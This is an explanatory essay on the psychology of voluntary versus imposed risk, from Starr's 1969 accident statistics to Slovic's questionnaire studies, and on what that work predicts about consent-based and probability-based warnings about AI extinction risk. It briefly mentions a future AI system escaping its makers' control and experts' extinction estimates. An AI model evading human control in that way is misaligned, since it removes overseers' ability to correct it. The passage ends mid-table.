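# Involuntary risk in the psychology of risk perception, and what it predicts about AI risk messages based on consent

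## Describing AI risk as imposed or as a probability

Psychologists who study risk perception ask how people judge dangers, and why the risks people fear or tolerate don't closely match the death figures. In one of the field's oldest claims, the American engineer Chauncey Starr argued from accident statistics in 1969 that people accept risks they choose at levels about a thousand times higher than risks others impose on them. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues later used questionnaires to find that people who rated a hazard as involuntary also tended to rate it as dreaded, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, a cluster the researchers named dread risk. People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) now use the same distinction when they tell the public that a few companies are gambling with everybody's life without asking anyone.

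At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 17 February 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the news agency AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He called this "a total dereliction of duty" (Courthouse News, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). Five months earlier, at an Axios conference in Washington, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discussed much the same danger and put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025).

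Russell's sentence is a consent message, which presents a risk as imposed on people without their consent. Amodei's is a probability message, which presents a risk as a numerical chance of harm. Psychologists have studied both kinds of message about other hazards for decades, and from Starr's and Slovic's work one would guess that consent messages provoke a stronger reaction.

### Where the numbers come from

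Amodei's 25% is less specific than its many repetitions suggest. The interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go very badly and a 75% chance that they go very well. He did not say that the 25% referred only to extinction.

Surveys of researchers use more exact wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The 1,321 respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, figures that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) restates. A minority with very high estimates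 pulls the mean up. Other respondents got a version about humans failing to control advanced AI, or one limited to the next hundred years. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%. A campaigner can therefore honestly cite "5%", "16%" or "nearly half say more than 10%" from the same survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* included the complaint that the framing of the question inflates the result.

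AI Impacts, which runs the series, asked the question again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio. About one in ten of those invited replied.

Unlike road-death rates, these figures can't be calculated from past cases, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to count. Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

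Russell's image of Russian roulette also implies a probability. With one round in six chambers, the game kills one time in six, or 16.7%, which is almost exactly the mean of the 2023 survey. In the notes on a podcast interview in StationLM's *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett*, Russell himself says that the probability of extinction is worse than in Russian roulette, and that the developers themselves think so. An experiment that compared Russell's sentence with "researchers say 5%" would therefore change both the implied odds and the question of permission, and could not show which of them had moved the reader.

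The same problem spoils the best natural experiment so far. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team (alignment is the work of making AI systems follow human intentions), backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Hubinger was giving his personal view, not the company's, and rated the risk from present models as low. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) judged that his support made the warning "vastly more explosive". The number may have had this effect, but so may his seniority or his admission that Anthropic had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control. Newspapers could have put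 either "gambling with our lives" or the percentage in their headlines, and Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) used the percentage.

### Who argues from consent

In New Delhi, Russell blamed governments. He told AFP that the heads of the main AI companies would each like to disarm, but that none can do it alone because investors would fire them. On this account, the companies take the risk and governments allow it. The headline of Bove (2026), *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, blames the executives instead, as Russell himself has on other occasions. His bluntest version is in StationLM's podcast notes: "Without our permission, they're coming into our houses". He then describes them holding a gun to the children's heads. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, has also used the roulette image. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical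 Race to Build Superintelligence* extends the complaint to existing harms, including the flood of machine-made text and the use of other people's work for profit, and says that the companies let AI loose "without our permission or consent".

The most careful treatment is *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), by Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Häggström imagines you in a taxi with two family members as a bridge ahead is lifting. The driver asks the three of you whether he should jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You say no. Häggström then compares the driver with Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model, and finds three differences. The taxi's odds are known, while nobody has reliable odds for the model. The model could also do far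 more good or harm. Finally, the driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked almost none of the eight billion people concerned. Häggström thinks each difference strengthens Altman's duty of restraint.

Häggström asks for collective, democratic consent to AI risk, and does not conclude that Altman needs the consent of every individual. Informed consent comes from medicine, where a patient can refuse treatment. If every person on earth could veto a large engineering project in the same way, no such project would ever go ahead, including the kind that made past societies rich. Yet Häggström also reports the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that the term "informed consent" no longer applies once individuals lose the right to opt out. The democratic consent Häggström asks for would require elections that put AI risk at the centre of the campaign and voters who know the subject, and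 he writes that "at present, we have none of this".

Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at the American news site Vox, in 2024 disputed the claim that the public has already consented to AI by using it. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but Samuel argued that most of them know little about the technology's costs, and that many people adopt a tool because they fear falling behind at work without it. Her third point, which seems the strongest, is that agreeing to use a chatbot does not mean agreeing to the project of building a machine that outperforms humans at everything. She also addressed the objection that voters are too ignorant to direct innovation. She granted that they should not write the technical rules, but held that they can say which direction they want society to take.

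Samuel also answers the objection that nobody asked the public about the printing press or the telegraph. She replies that those inventions did not threaten to wipe out humanity, and that governments at least attempted treaties on technologies that did, such as nuclear and biological weapons. This is a fair answer, but it makes the need for consent depend on the size of the danger. Häggström's argument does too, since he says that if a new model had a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of ending civilisation, it would hardly be worth raising an eyebrow. The moral argument from consent therefore needs some estimate of the risk, even when the speaker doesn't state one. Only experiments can show whether a listener's anger also depends on the size of the risk.

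### Choice, control and consent

The word "imposed" combines several ideas that psychologists distinguish. A voluntary risk is one that a person chose and could reasonably have avoided. An involuntary risk is one that a person is exposed to without having chosen it. Perceived control is a person's belief that, once exposed, they can change the outcome through their own actions. Consent is agreement by the people exposed, who know what they are agreeing to and can refuse.

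An airline passenger's risk is voluntary, since she could have taken the train or stayed at home. But she has no control over it, because nothing she does during the flight makes a crash more or less likely. A pedestrian on a city street can reduce his risk a good deal by looking both ways, waiting for the light and keeping off the kerb. His risk is still largely involuntary, since nobody asked him whether cars should fill the street and he cannot live in the city and avoid them.

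Consent to a risk does not always make exposure to it voluntary. A patient who will die without an operation may sign the consent form knowing exactly what it says, but she has no reasonable alternative. Similarly, if a voter opposes a dam upstream of his house and loses the referendum, his town has consented but he is still exposed against his will. The democratic consent that Häggström wants would answer the charge that nobody asked the public, but the risk would still be involuntary for the many people on the losing side.

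An office worker who uses a chatbot may be in several of these positions at once. If she could easily do without it, she takes on the risk of its errors voluntarily, and she has some control over that risk because she can check the answers. If her employer expects her to use it, as in Samuel's example of tools people dare not give up, it is doubtful that she chose the risk. She has neither choice nor control over the risk that a future system escapes its makers, and no one has asked for her consent. Russell's gun in the house conveys a lack of choice, control and consent all at once, so a strong reaction to it would not show which of these people mind lacking.

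"Control" has a second meaning in AI debates that is easy to confuse with the psychologists' one. In the 2023 survey, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" referred to engineers being unable to keep a machine within bounds. Perceived control is whether the person who hears the warning thinks anything she does will affect what happens to her. Better engineering could keep machines within bounds without increasing her perceived control.

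### Estimate, riskiness and tolerance

A message about AI risk could change a listener's estimate of the chance of harm, her perceived risk, or the level of risk she finds acceptable. Perceived risk is how risky she judges AI to be when asked, which need not rise or fall with expected deaths. Acceptable risk is the level that people say, or show by their behaviour, they will tolerate for a given benefit. A demand for regulation often means they think the risk exceeds that level.

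Among people who work on or study AI, the level of risk they estimate often differs from the level they would accept. Axios reports that Elon Musk has put the chance of catastrophe as high as 20%, and that he has also said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to a bad outcome because he would at least like to be alive to see it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, gives 2% as the highest chance of extinction he would accept before calling for AI development to stop, and calls this limit his "Faust parameter". Häggström declines to name his own limit but puts it far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double digits. He also warns about applying such a limit to one product at a time, because if every new model carried an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of survival would fall below 50% at the thirty-fifth release.

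The latest AI Impacts survey shows the same separation across a large group of researchers. When the versions of the extinction question are pooled, 51% of the researchers gave the worst outcomes a chance of at least 10%. Portfolio reports that when asked what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. Axios pointed out that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. That is surely right about planes, but many of the people who build AI seem to accept a similar risk from their own field.

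A probability message gives the chance of harm and leaves listeners to decide whether it is too high. A consent message is an objection to how the risk came about, and it adds no information about the chance of harm unless, like Russell's, it includes odds in its metaphor. Even so, someone who hears that companies went ahead without asking may infer that they are reckless and raise her estimate of the chance of harm.

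Stating a probability can also reassure people. Before the talks at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the self-selected audience answered a slightly reworded version of the 2023 survey question. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The researchers' median of 5% would have reassured anyone whose own estimate was near that mean.

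Few studies in this field measure all three reactions. Starr's accident statistics are evidence of the risks people tolerate in practice, but not of how likely they thought an accident was. Slovic's questionnaires mainly measure how risky people judge a hazard to be and the qualities associated with that judgment. Opinion polls on AI tend to measure support for regulation, and a rise in that support after a consent message would not show that people had come to think the danger more likely.

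## Accident statistics: Starr's comparison of voluntary and involuntary risks

Starr published his comparison in *Science* in 1969, when American electricity companies were proposing nuclear power stations and people were asking whether the stations would be safe. Engineers had no agreed standard for how rare an accident had to be before a plant was safe enough. Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked for an answer in the dangers that Americans already lived with. He used accident and spending records to infer what people wanted, instead of asking them, a method called revealed preferences.

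To infer a preference from a death rate, Starr had to assume that society had already found an acceptable balance between each technology's benefits and the deaths it caused, by trial and error over many years. On this view, if cars had killed more people than the public would tolerate, people would have driven less or demanded safer cars until the deaths came down. The remaining death rate is then roughly the rate society accepts. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote Starr's two premises, which were that national accident records are good enough to reveal consistent patterns in the deaths, and that the preferences behind them are "sufficiently enduring to permit their use for predictive purposes".

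### Two numbers for each activity

Starr described each activity by its risk and its benefit. He measured risk in deaths per person-hour of exposure. In an invented example, if a million people each skied for 50 hours in a winter and 50 of them died skiing, the risk would be 50 deaths in 50 million person-hours, or one death per million person-hours. This measure let him compare a sport that people practise for a few days a year with earthquakes and floods, which threaten a whole population day and night.

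Starr measured the benefit of an activity as its average yearly value, in dollars, to each person involved. He used the amount an average participant spent on the activity if it was voluntary, and its contribution to the average person's income if it was involuntary. For electricity, for instance, he considered how far gross national product (GNP, the total output of the economy) might fall without it. Output tends to rise with energy use, and about 35% of the energy Americans consumed went into generating electricity. He put the benefit at about $1,000 a year for each person, almost a quarter of GNP per head.

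He then plotted the activities on a chart with benefit along the bottom and risk up the side. Both scales were logarithmic, so each equal step multiplied the quantity by the same amount. One curve ran through voluntary activities such as hunting, skiing, smoking and private flying. The curve for involuntary risks ran through four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Otway and Cohen cite a private communication from Starr for that list of four.

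Starr concluded from the gap between the voluntary and involuntary curves that the public seemed "willing to accept 'voluntary' risks roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. The comparison is between activities of equal benefit, so it does not mean that every chosen activity is a thousand times deadlier than every imposed one.

Starr also found that the acceptable risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Miners' accident rates likewise seemed to rise with the cube of their hourly wage.

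In the 1960s about one American in a hundred died each year, most of them from disease. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is roughly one death per million person-hours. Starr also noticed that as more Americans took to driving, the hourly risk of driving fell until it settled just below the risk from disease. He suggested that people use the death rate from disease as a psychological yardstick when they judge how much other risk to accept.

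### The same data with fitted lines

Otway was working on a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. He and Cohen thought Starr's formulas were oddly neat, given how many things influence people's attitudes to risk, and they worried that other writers had begun to treat the formulas as laws of behaviour. They therefore repeated the analysis with Starr's own data, and Starr commented on a draft of their paper.

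Otway and Cohen started with the miners, whose whole wage cannot be payment for danger, since people in safe jobs earn wages too. They estimated that in 1967 coal companies paid about $2.00 an hour for the basic work. With this amount subtracted from each wage, accident rates rose in direct proportion to the remainder.

The same data can fit both rules. Suppose one mine pays $2.50 an hour and another pays $4.00 and has four times as many accidents. The higher wage is 1.6 times the lower, and 1.6 cubed is about four, so the cube law fits. Subtracting $2.00 from each wage leaves extra pay of 50 cents at the first mine and $2.00 at the second. That ratio is also four, so a straight line fits equally well.

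Their correction is rough too. The wage-setting handbooks they cite allow no more than 10% of total pay for hazard. That is 40 cents of a $4.00 wage, far less than the $2.00 their method leaves. They also found that larger coal mines generally paid better than small ones and had lower accident rates, the opposite of what we would expect if companies set wages mainly to compensate for danger. Connolly and Mazur, whose work they report, added other kinds of mining and data from several states, and saw no justification for inferring a cube law "or any relationship".

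Otway and Cohen then used a computer to fit lines to the points behind the two curves on the main chart. For the voluntary points, the best fit had risk rising as benefit to the power of 1.8. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily along the benefit axis because he had assigned it no benefit. Otway and Cohen left that point out and found that, for the other three, risk rose as roughly the sixth power of benefit.

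These powers matter because voluntary risk can stay 1,000 times involuntary risk only if both rise with the same power of the benefit. On logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the power. If both risks rise with the cube of the benefit, the lines are parallel and the ratio between the risks is the same at every level of benefit. If voluntary risk rises as the benefit to the power of 1.8 and involuntary risk as the benefit to the power of 6, a tenfold increase in benefit divides the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk by 10<sup>4.2</sup>, or about 16,000. The table starts from a ratio of 1,000 at one level of benefit and gives the ratio at other levels.

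| Benefit, relative to that level | Ratio if both powers are 3 | Ratio if the powers are 1.8 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1,000 | about 16 million |
| Half | 1,000 | about 18,000 |
| The same | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Double | 1,000 | about 54 |
| Ten times | 1,000 | about 0.06 |

The fitted lines cross at a little over five times the starting benefit. According to them, at ten times the starting benefit people would accept an involuntary risk about sixteen times larger than a voluntary one. This result is absurd, and Otway and Cohen did not endorse it. They used the lines only as an impartial test of the cube law, and warned that with so few points, changing a single one could alter the lines drastically. The same problem applies equally to Starr's factor of 1,000, which he read off the same few points.

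Electricity is the best example of a point that could move if the benefit were measured differently. Starr got his $1,000 by imagining the economy without electricity. Otway and Cohen instead used the gross product of the industries supplying electricity, gas and sanitary services, which was $25 billion. Even if electricity accounted for all of it, the benefit would be only about $100 a person. They did not claim that this number was better, and it surely understates what people would lose in a permanent blackout, since most would pay far more than their present bill to avoid one. But it is closer to the way Starr valued skiing and hunting, where he counted what people spent and ignored how much they would miss the sport, so he was not measuring quite the same kind of benefit for chosen and imposed risks.

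Estimating the benefit of electricity at $100 instead of $1,000 is defensible, and it would make electric power look like a voluntary risk. Under Starr's cube law, the acceptable risk at a benefit of $100 is a thousandth of the acceptable risk at $1,000. Suppose electricity lies on the involuntary curve at $1,000. If the benefit is really $100 and the death rate is unchanged, electricity lies 1,000 times above the involuntary curve, which is where the voluntary curve runs.

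Otway and Cohen also doubted Starr's suggestion that people use the risk of death from disease as a yardstick for judging other risks. While participation in car travel grew about sevenfold, Americans' disposable income grew about fourfold after inflation, so more people may have driven simply because more could afford a car. Otway and Cohen thought readers of Starr's charts could easily suppose that falling risk had caused the growth in driving, though Starr had not claimed this.

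### Are drivers and airline passengers involuntary?

Many people would call two of the four activities on Starr's involuntary curve voluntary. *Risk Acceptance Criteria or “How Safe is Safe Enough?”* (Cornwell and Meyer, 1997), written for a seminar held by Venezuela's state oil company, gives driving a car and flying in an aeroplane as examples of voluntary risk when it explains Starr's method. It then calls his factor of 1,000 "an important cornerstone" of later safety criteria.

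Whether driving is voluntary depends on the driver. A commuter in a town without buses may have no reasonable alternative, but that is harder to say of a family flying to a holiday resort. If driving and flying both count as voluntary, Starr's involuntary curve is left with electric power and natural hazards. Only electric power has an estimated benefit, so the curve's slope can't be calculated.

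Cornwell and Meyer list safety limits that differ by a factor of 1,000, as much as Starr's voluntary and involuntary curves. Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed to treat a yearly risk of death above one in a million as unacceptable for large developments near hazardous industrial sites. The Venezuelan oil company set its own limit for a project at one in a thousand. These limits do not suggest that engineers have since found a stable level of tolerance for involuntary risk. However, a regulator planning land use and an oil company judging its own projects have different reasons for setting a limit, and neither was measuring what the neighbours would accept.

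### A quarrel over nuclear power

In January 1970, before the recalculation, the geneticist and Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg attacked Starr's paper in his newspaper column. He wanted to shift the burden of risk from untried technologies from "a helpless consumer public" to those who promote and profit from them. He thought a calculation like Starr's had its place, but compared it to the only poker game in town, which people join because there is no better one and should not expect to win.

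Starr's example was nuclear power. He had counted four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts. According to the column, he then used this number as the standard for a nuclear plant. A plant whose accidents each caused ten fatal cancers would meet the standard if it ran for two and a half years between accidents. The owners would want far fewer accidents, since they needed the plant to last at least 30 years to recover their investment.

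Lederberg replied that nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500. The same arithmetic would permit an accident every fifteen months if each caused five cancers, but only one every 125 years if each caused 500. The calculation also left out genetic mutations and injuries to unborn children.

He then compared using electricity at home with living near reactors. At home he could pay for safer wiring, look after his appliances and teach his family to be careful, which brought his risk of electrocution below the average. He could buy no comparable protection against a nuclear accident, and he was "not sure where [he] could emigrate". The wiring illustrates control, because he could hardly live without electricity but could make it safer. His remark about emigrating concerns choice, meaning whether he could avoid the exposure at all.

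In a letter from UCLA (1970), Starr answered that he had made "no attempt to establish or advocate social value criteria", and had not used the analysis to argue for nuclear power. He called the analysis approximate and exploratory. Counting deaths was only the first phase, and a more complete study should also count disabilities and other costs. He denied having set the four deaths a year as a target for reactors. He had meant that owners with a large investment to protect may need a safer plant than the public would insist on.

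Starr also wrote, correctly, that home wiring was irrelevant to a comparison of nuclear and fossil-fuel power, because people use electricity at home in the same way whichever plant it comes from. But he accepted that the example was relevant to the difference between voluntary and involuntary exposure, which he called a principal point of his paper.

Otway and Cohen thought Starr's caveats proper, and noted that he had referred to the factor of 1,000 and his other results only as "interesting points". But his denial that he was setting criteria is hard to reconcile with his premise that past preferences can be used for prediction, because someone who can predict what risk the public will accept has most of what they need to set a standard. The engineers who later based safety criteria on his factor were more confident in it than he was, but their use of it followed naturally from his premise.

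Lederberg's short, undated memo, *Note on Starr's analysis*, is more sympathetic to Starr than the column. He expressed the value of an activity as the money it costs plus an adjusted value for its risk. He saw no logical reason why the risk term should generally vary with the money. But he thought Starr was probably right to deny that the risk term is much larger than the money in some cases, such as when the danger can rise and fall without visibly affecting what people pay. He then listed remaining problems, including whether people know the risk, whether they enjoy it, and where one activity ends and another begins. For example, he asked whether an analyst should count all knives together or classify them by length and sharpness.

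### Exposure without approval

Even with perfect figures, it would be hard to infer people's preferences from the involuntary risks they face. A skier could have stayed at home, so her skiing is some evidence that she accepts the danger. But a family living downwind of a coal-fired power station may have hated the smoke for years without being able to stop it, and the accident records would be the same if they had approved of it. Natural hazards are an even clearer case, because no society decided how often they should happen. Earthquakes, for example, kill few people per hour of exposure mainly because large ones are rare.

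Voters can press governments to regulate cars and power stations, so Starr's defenders could argue with some force that a risk that persists for decades must at least be politically tolerable. But a majority may tolerate a risk that falls mostly on other people, and an industry may block a rule that most voters want.

Ignorance also weakens the evidence on voluntary risks. Many of the smokers who died in the 1960s had started long before 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, yet Starr's chart includes their deaths as a risk they accepted. Otway and Cohen add that people with better information might choose differently in future even if their preferences stayed the same. Preferences may also change, particularly when new technology is changing society quickly.

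The activities on the two curves differ in more than whether people choose them. Skiers enjoy themselves, can slow down, and usually die one at a time, whereas people near a power station get no thrill from it, cannot operate its controls, and could be killed in large numbers by one bad accident. The "thrill values" in Lederberg's memo are especially awkward for Starr's comparison, because danger is part of the appeal for some climbers and skiers. Otway and Cohen observe that people often take risks for social reasons such as prestige, and may worry more about losing face than about getting hurt.

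Starr's comparison also suffers from selection bias. The skiing figures cover only people who thought skiing was safe enough to do, whereas nearly everyone uses electricity, including the most cautious. Starr was therefore comparing the risk tolerance of enthusiasts with that of the whole population. The enthusiasts would probably accept more danger from their sport even if nobody cared whether a risk was voluntary.

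### What is left of the factor of 1,000

Otway and Cohen rejected any numerical ratio based on Starr's data as speculative. They still thought that two features of voluntary risk-taking, control over the outcome and the possibility of avoiding exposure, seemed to play an important part in whether people accept a risk. Starr's figures cannot show which of the two matters more, because skiers and hunters have both and people living near a power station have neither.

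It is still plausible that people tolerate more danger when they have chosen it, and Starr's chart is weak evidence that they do. But the chart does not provide a multiplier for a new technology such as advanced AI, and it cannot separate the effect of choice from the effects of enjoyment, ignorance or self-selection. Slovic and his colleagues answered Starr with a questionnaire study, which at least let them ask people directly how voluntary each risk seemed and how much of it they would accept.

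## Questionnaires: how people rate many hazards at once

Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two co-authors published their questionnaire study in 1978. They asked 76 people in Oregon, all members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation) or their spouses, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Unlike Starr, they relied on expressed preferences, the preferences people state when asked.

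In a method called the psychometric paradigm, many people rate many hazards on many characteristics, and researchers look for ratings that rise and fall together. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the original study 35 years later with almost the same wording, and their paper, *What makes risk acceptable?*, describes both versions.

Some respondents judged benefits and others judged risks. Those judging risk considered only the chance of dying. They gave the least risky activity a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice the risk. Everyone then said whether each activity's present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it should be. They could also say how many times riskier it could be and still be acceptable. The acceptable risk is the perceived risk divided by how many times safer people want the activity to be. If motorcycles score 60 and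 people want them three times safer, the acceptable risk is 20.

Finally, the respondents rated every activity on nine seven-point scales. One scale measured whether people take on the risk voluntarily. Another measured perceived control, meaning whether someone already exposed can avoid death or serious injury through skill or diligence. The other seven covered how soon the harm comes, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how new it is, whether it kills many people at once, how much gut-level dread it arouses, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

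### What the League members accepted

League members judged an activity too risky in half of their ratings. In another 40% they judged the risk acceptable, and in 10% they said it could be higher. This counts against Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance. However, people who ask for safer cars in a questionnaire don't have to pay for them. The instructions were to call a risk acceptable if more safety would not be worth its cost, but nobody can know how seriously respondents took the cost.

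The League members' ratings of present risk were largely unrelated to their ratings of benefit. Acceptable risk rose with benefit, as Starr had claimed, but only loosely. The correlation was 0.42 among those who judged risks first and 0.31 among those who judged benefits first. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other. Benefit therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in acceptable risk in the first group and about 10% in the second.

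Involuntariness was almost unrelated to perceived risk, with a correlation of 0.08. Perceived control was no more strongly related to it. The League members rated activities as riskier the more they dreaded them and the more likely they thought an accident was to be fatal, with correlations of about 0.65 for each.

That result concerns perceived risk, whereas Starr wrote about acceptable risk. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein disagreed with Starr more gently about acceptable risk. Their review of the first few years of this research, *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, concluded that familiarity, control, catastrophic potential, equity (whether those who bear the risk also get the benefit) and knowledge seemed to matter as well as voluntariness.

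### Chosen risks near the top of the list

The review also compares how four groups ranked the 30 activities, with 1 as the riskiest. One of the groups, the Active Club, was a business and professional club.

| Activity | League members | Experts | Students | Active Club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 20 | 1 | 8 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Handguns | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
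| Motorcycles | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| X-rays | 22 | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Food preservatives | 25 | 14 | 12 | 28 |
| Vaccinations | 30 | 25 | 29 | 29 |

The League did not consistently rank involuntary hazards above voluntary ones. Writers on risk often cite the top row, where the League ranked nuclear power first and the experts ranked it twentieth. On its own, that row looks like good evidence that people fear what others impose on them. But the League also ranked motor vehicles second, smoking fourth, and motorcycling, which is clearly voluntary, fifth. It ranked food preservatives, which the review gives as an example of an involuntary hazard in Starr's sense, twenty-fifth.

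The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity causes in a year. When lay people were asked to estimate those deaths, their answers were somewhat like the experts'. But when asked how risky an activity was, they also considered whether it could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations. So the League members' fear of nuclear power was not simply a mistake about the death toll.

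### Where involuntariness falls on the map

Many of the nine scales overlap. People who rate a hazard as involuntary also tend to rate it as hard to control and poorly understood. Factor analysis reduces such overlapping scales to a few underlying dimensions.

The analyst starts with a table of average ratings, with one row for each of the 30 activities and one column for each of the nine traits, and calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. A computer then finds a weighted mixture of the nine columns, called a factor, that explains as much of the variation between activities as possible. It removes the variation explained by this factor and finds a second factor in what remains. Each trait has a loading on each factor, which is the correlation between the two. Each activity gets a score on both factors, so the analyst can plot it as a point on a map. Finally, the analyst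 looks at which traits load heavily on each factor and chooses a name for it.

Fischhoff and his colleagues were the first to test Starr's idea with a questionnaire, in 1978. Involuntariness had a loading of 0.89 on a factor they named technological risk, which later writers call unknown risk. That factor therefore accounts for 79% (0.89 squared) of the variation in how involuntary the activities seemed. Involuntariness had a loading of 0.03 on the other factor, which they named severity and later writers call dread risk. So the involuntary hazards in this study were mainly the new and poorly understood ones, and they were no more likely than others to score high on severity.

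When the group tried a longer list of 81 hazards and 18 traits, involuntariness moved and was now grouped with dread. That study produced the map that Slovic published in *Science* in 1987, which became the standard picture of the field. One axis of the map is dread risk, which is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, unfair and involuntary. In the version printed in the review by Slovic and colleagues, "voluntary" is one of eleven labels at the low end of this axis. Others include controllable, equitable, not fatal, easily reduced and low risk to future generations. The second axis is unknown risk, which is high for hazards that people see as unobservable, new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood.

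Nuclear reactors, radioactive waste and DNA technology were both dreaded and unfamiliar. Nerve gas and large dams were dreaded but familiar, while microwave ovens and chlorinated water were unfamiliar but not dreaded. Bicycles and power mowers were familiar and not dreaded. Researchers have since put AI on similar scales.

Involuntariness probably moved because the list of hazards changed. The 1978 list included food colouring, preservatives and antibiotics, which people don't entirely choose or fully understand, but which nobody expects to kill many people at once. The longer list added nerve gas accidents and fallout from nuclear weapons, where nobody chooses the exposure and thousands may die. A trait's place on the map depends on which hazards the researcher included. The two-factor pattern is more stable. Slovic and colleagues found it among both experts and lay groups, and it held when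 they split nuclear power into several hazards such as uranium mining and waste transport.

The higher a hazard scores on dread risk, the riskier laypeople judge it, the more they want the risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they favour. Unknown risk matters more for how people interpret an accident. In one study, 78 students rated how far an accident that killed one or two people would be a warning that similar or worse ones might follow. The ratings correlated 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.92 with the two combined. Slovic and his colleagues used this to explain why the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody at the time, did so much damage to the nuclear industry.

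### Involuntariness or its companions

If involuntariness is one of eleven traits that tend to occur together, people who seem to object to it may be objecting to one of the other ten. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) raised this possibility in *Facts and Fears*. According to a blog summary of the paper, they had not set out to test Starr's hypothesis, but their results suggested that people may want strict standards for involuntary hazards because such hazards are so often catastrophic. The summary also says that acceptable risk was more closely related to benefit than to voluntariness.

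The argument explains some reactions that a dislike of involuntary risk does not. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a different chapter from the same year, compares nuclear power with diagnostic X-rays. Both expose people to radiation, and the chapter describes their risks as similar, yet people dread nuclear power and often underestimate the danger of X-rays. The chapter traces the difference to nuclear weapons, which led people to see reactors as uncontrollable, lethal and potentially catastrophic. The accident that opponents of nuclear power had in mind would kill hundreds of thousands of people, or even millions. People who expect that many deaths have enough reason to oppose a power station, whether or not anyone asked for their consent.

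When two traits almost always occur together, nobody can tell from the ratings which one people mind. Involuntariness could therefore still matter even though it usually accompanies other traits, such as the potential for catastrophe, and the same uncertainty applies to those traits. To separate them, researchers need hazards that have one trait without the other, and a questionnaire includes a few of these at best.

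### The repeat in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber collected ratings that allow such a comparison. In August 2013 they recruited 83 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded eight who were clearly not reading the instructions. The other 75 judged the same 30 activities. Their ranking by perceived risk was close to the League's (a correlation of 0.83), even though three and a half decades had passed and the respondents were anonymous online workers rather than members of a civic club.

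The table gives some of their average ratings. The trait scales run from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more involuntary, controllable, catastrophic or dreaded. The perceived risk scale starts at 10.

| Activity | Involuntary | Controllable | Catastrophic | Dread | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 64 |
| Surgery | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 45 |
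| Food preservatives | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 17 |
| X-rays | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.9 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 34 |
| Handguns | 2.8 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 77 |
| Smoking | 1.7 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 56 |

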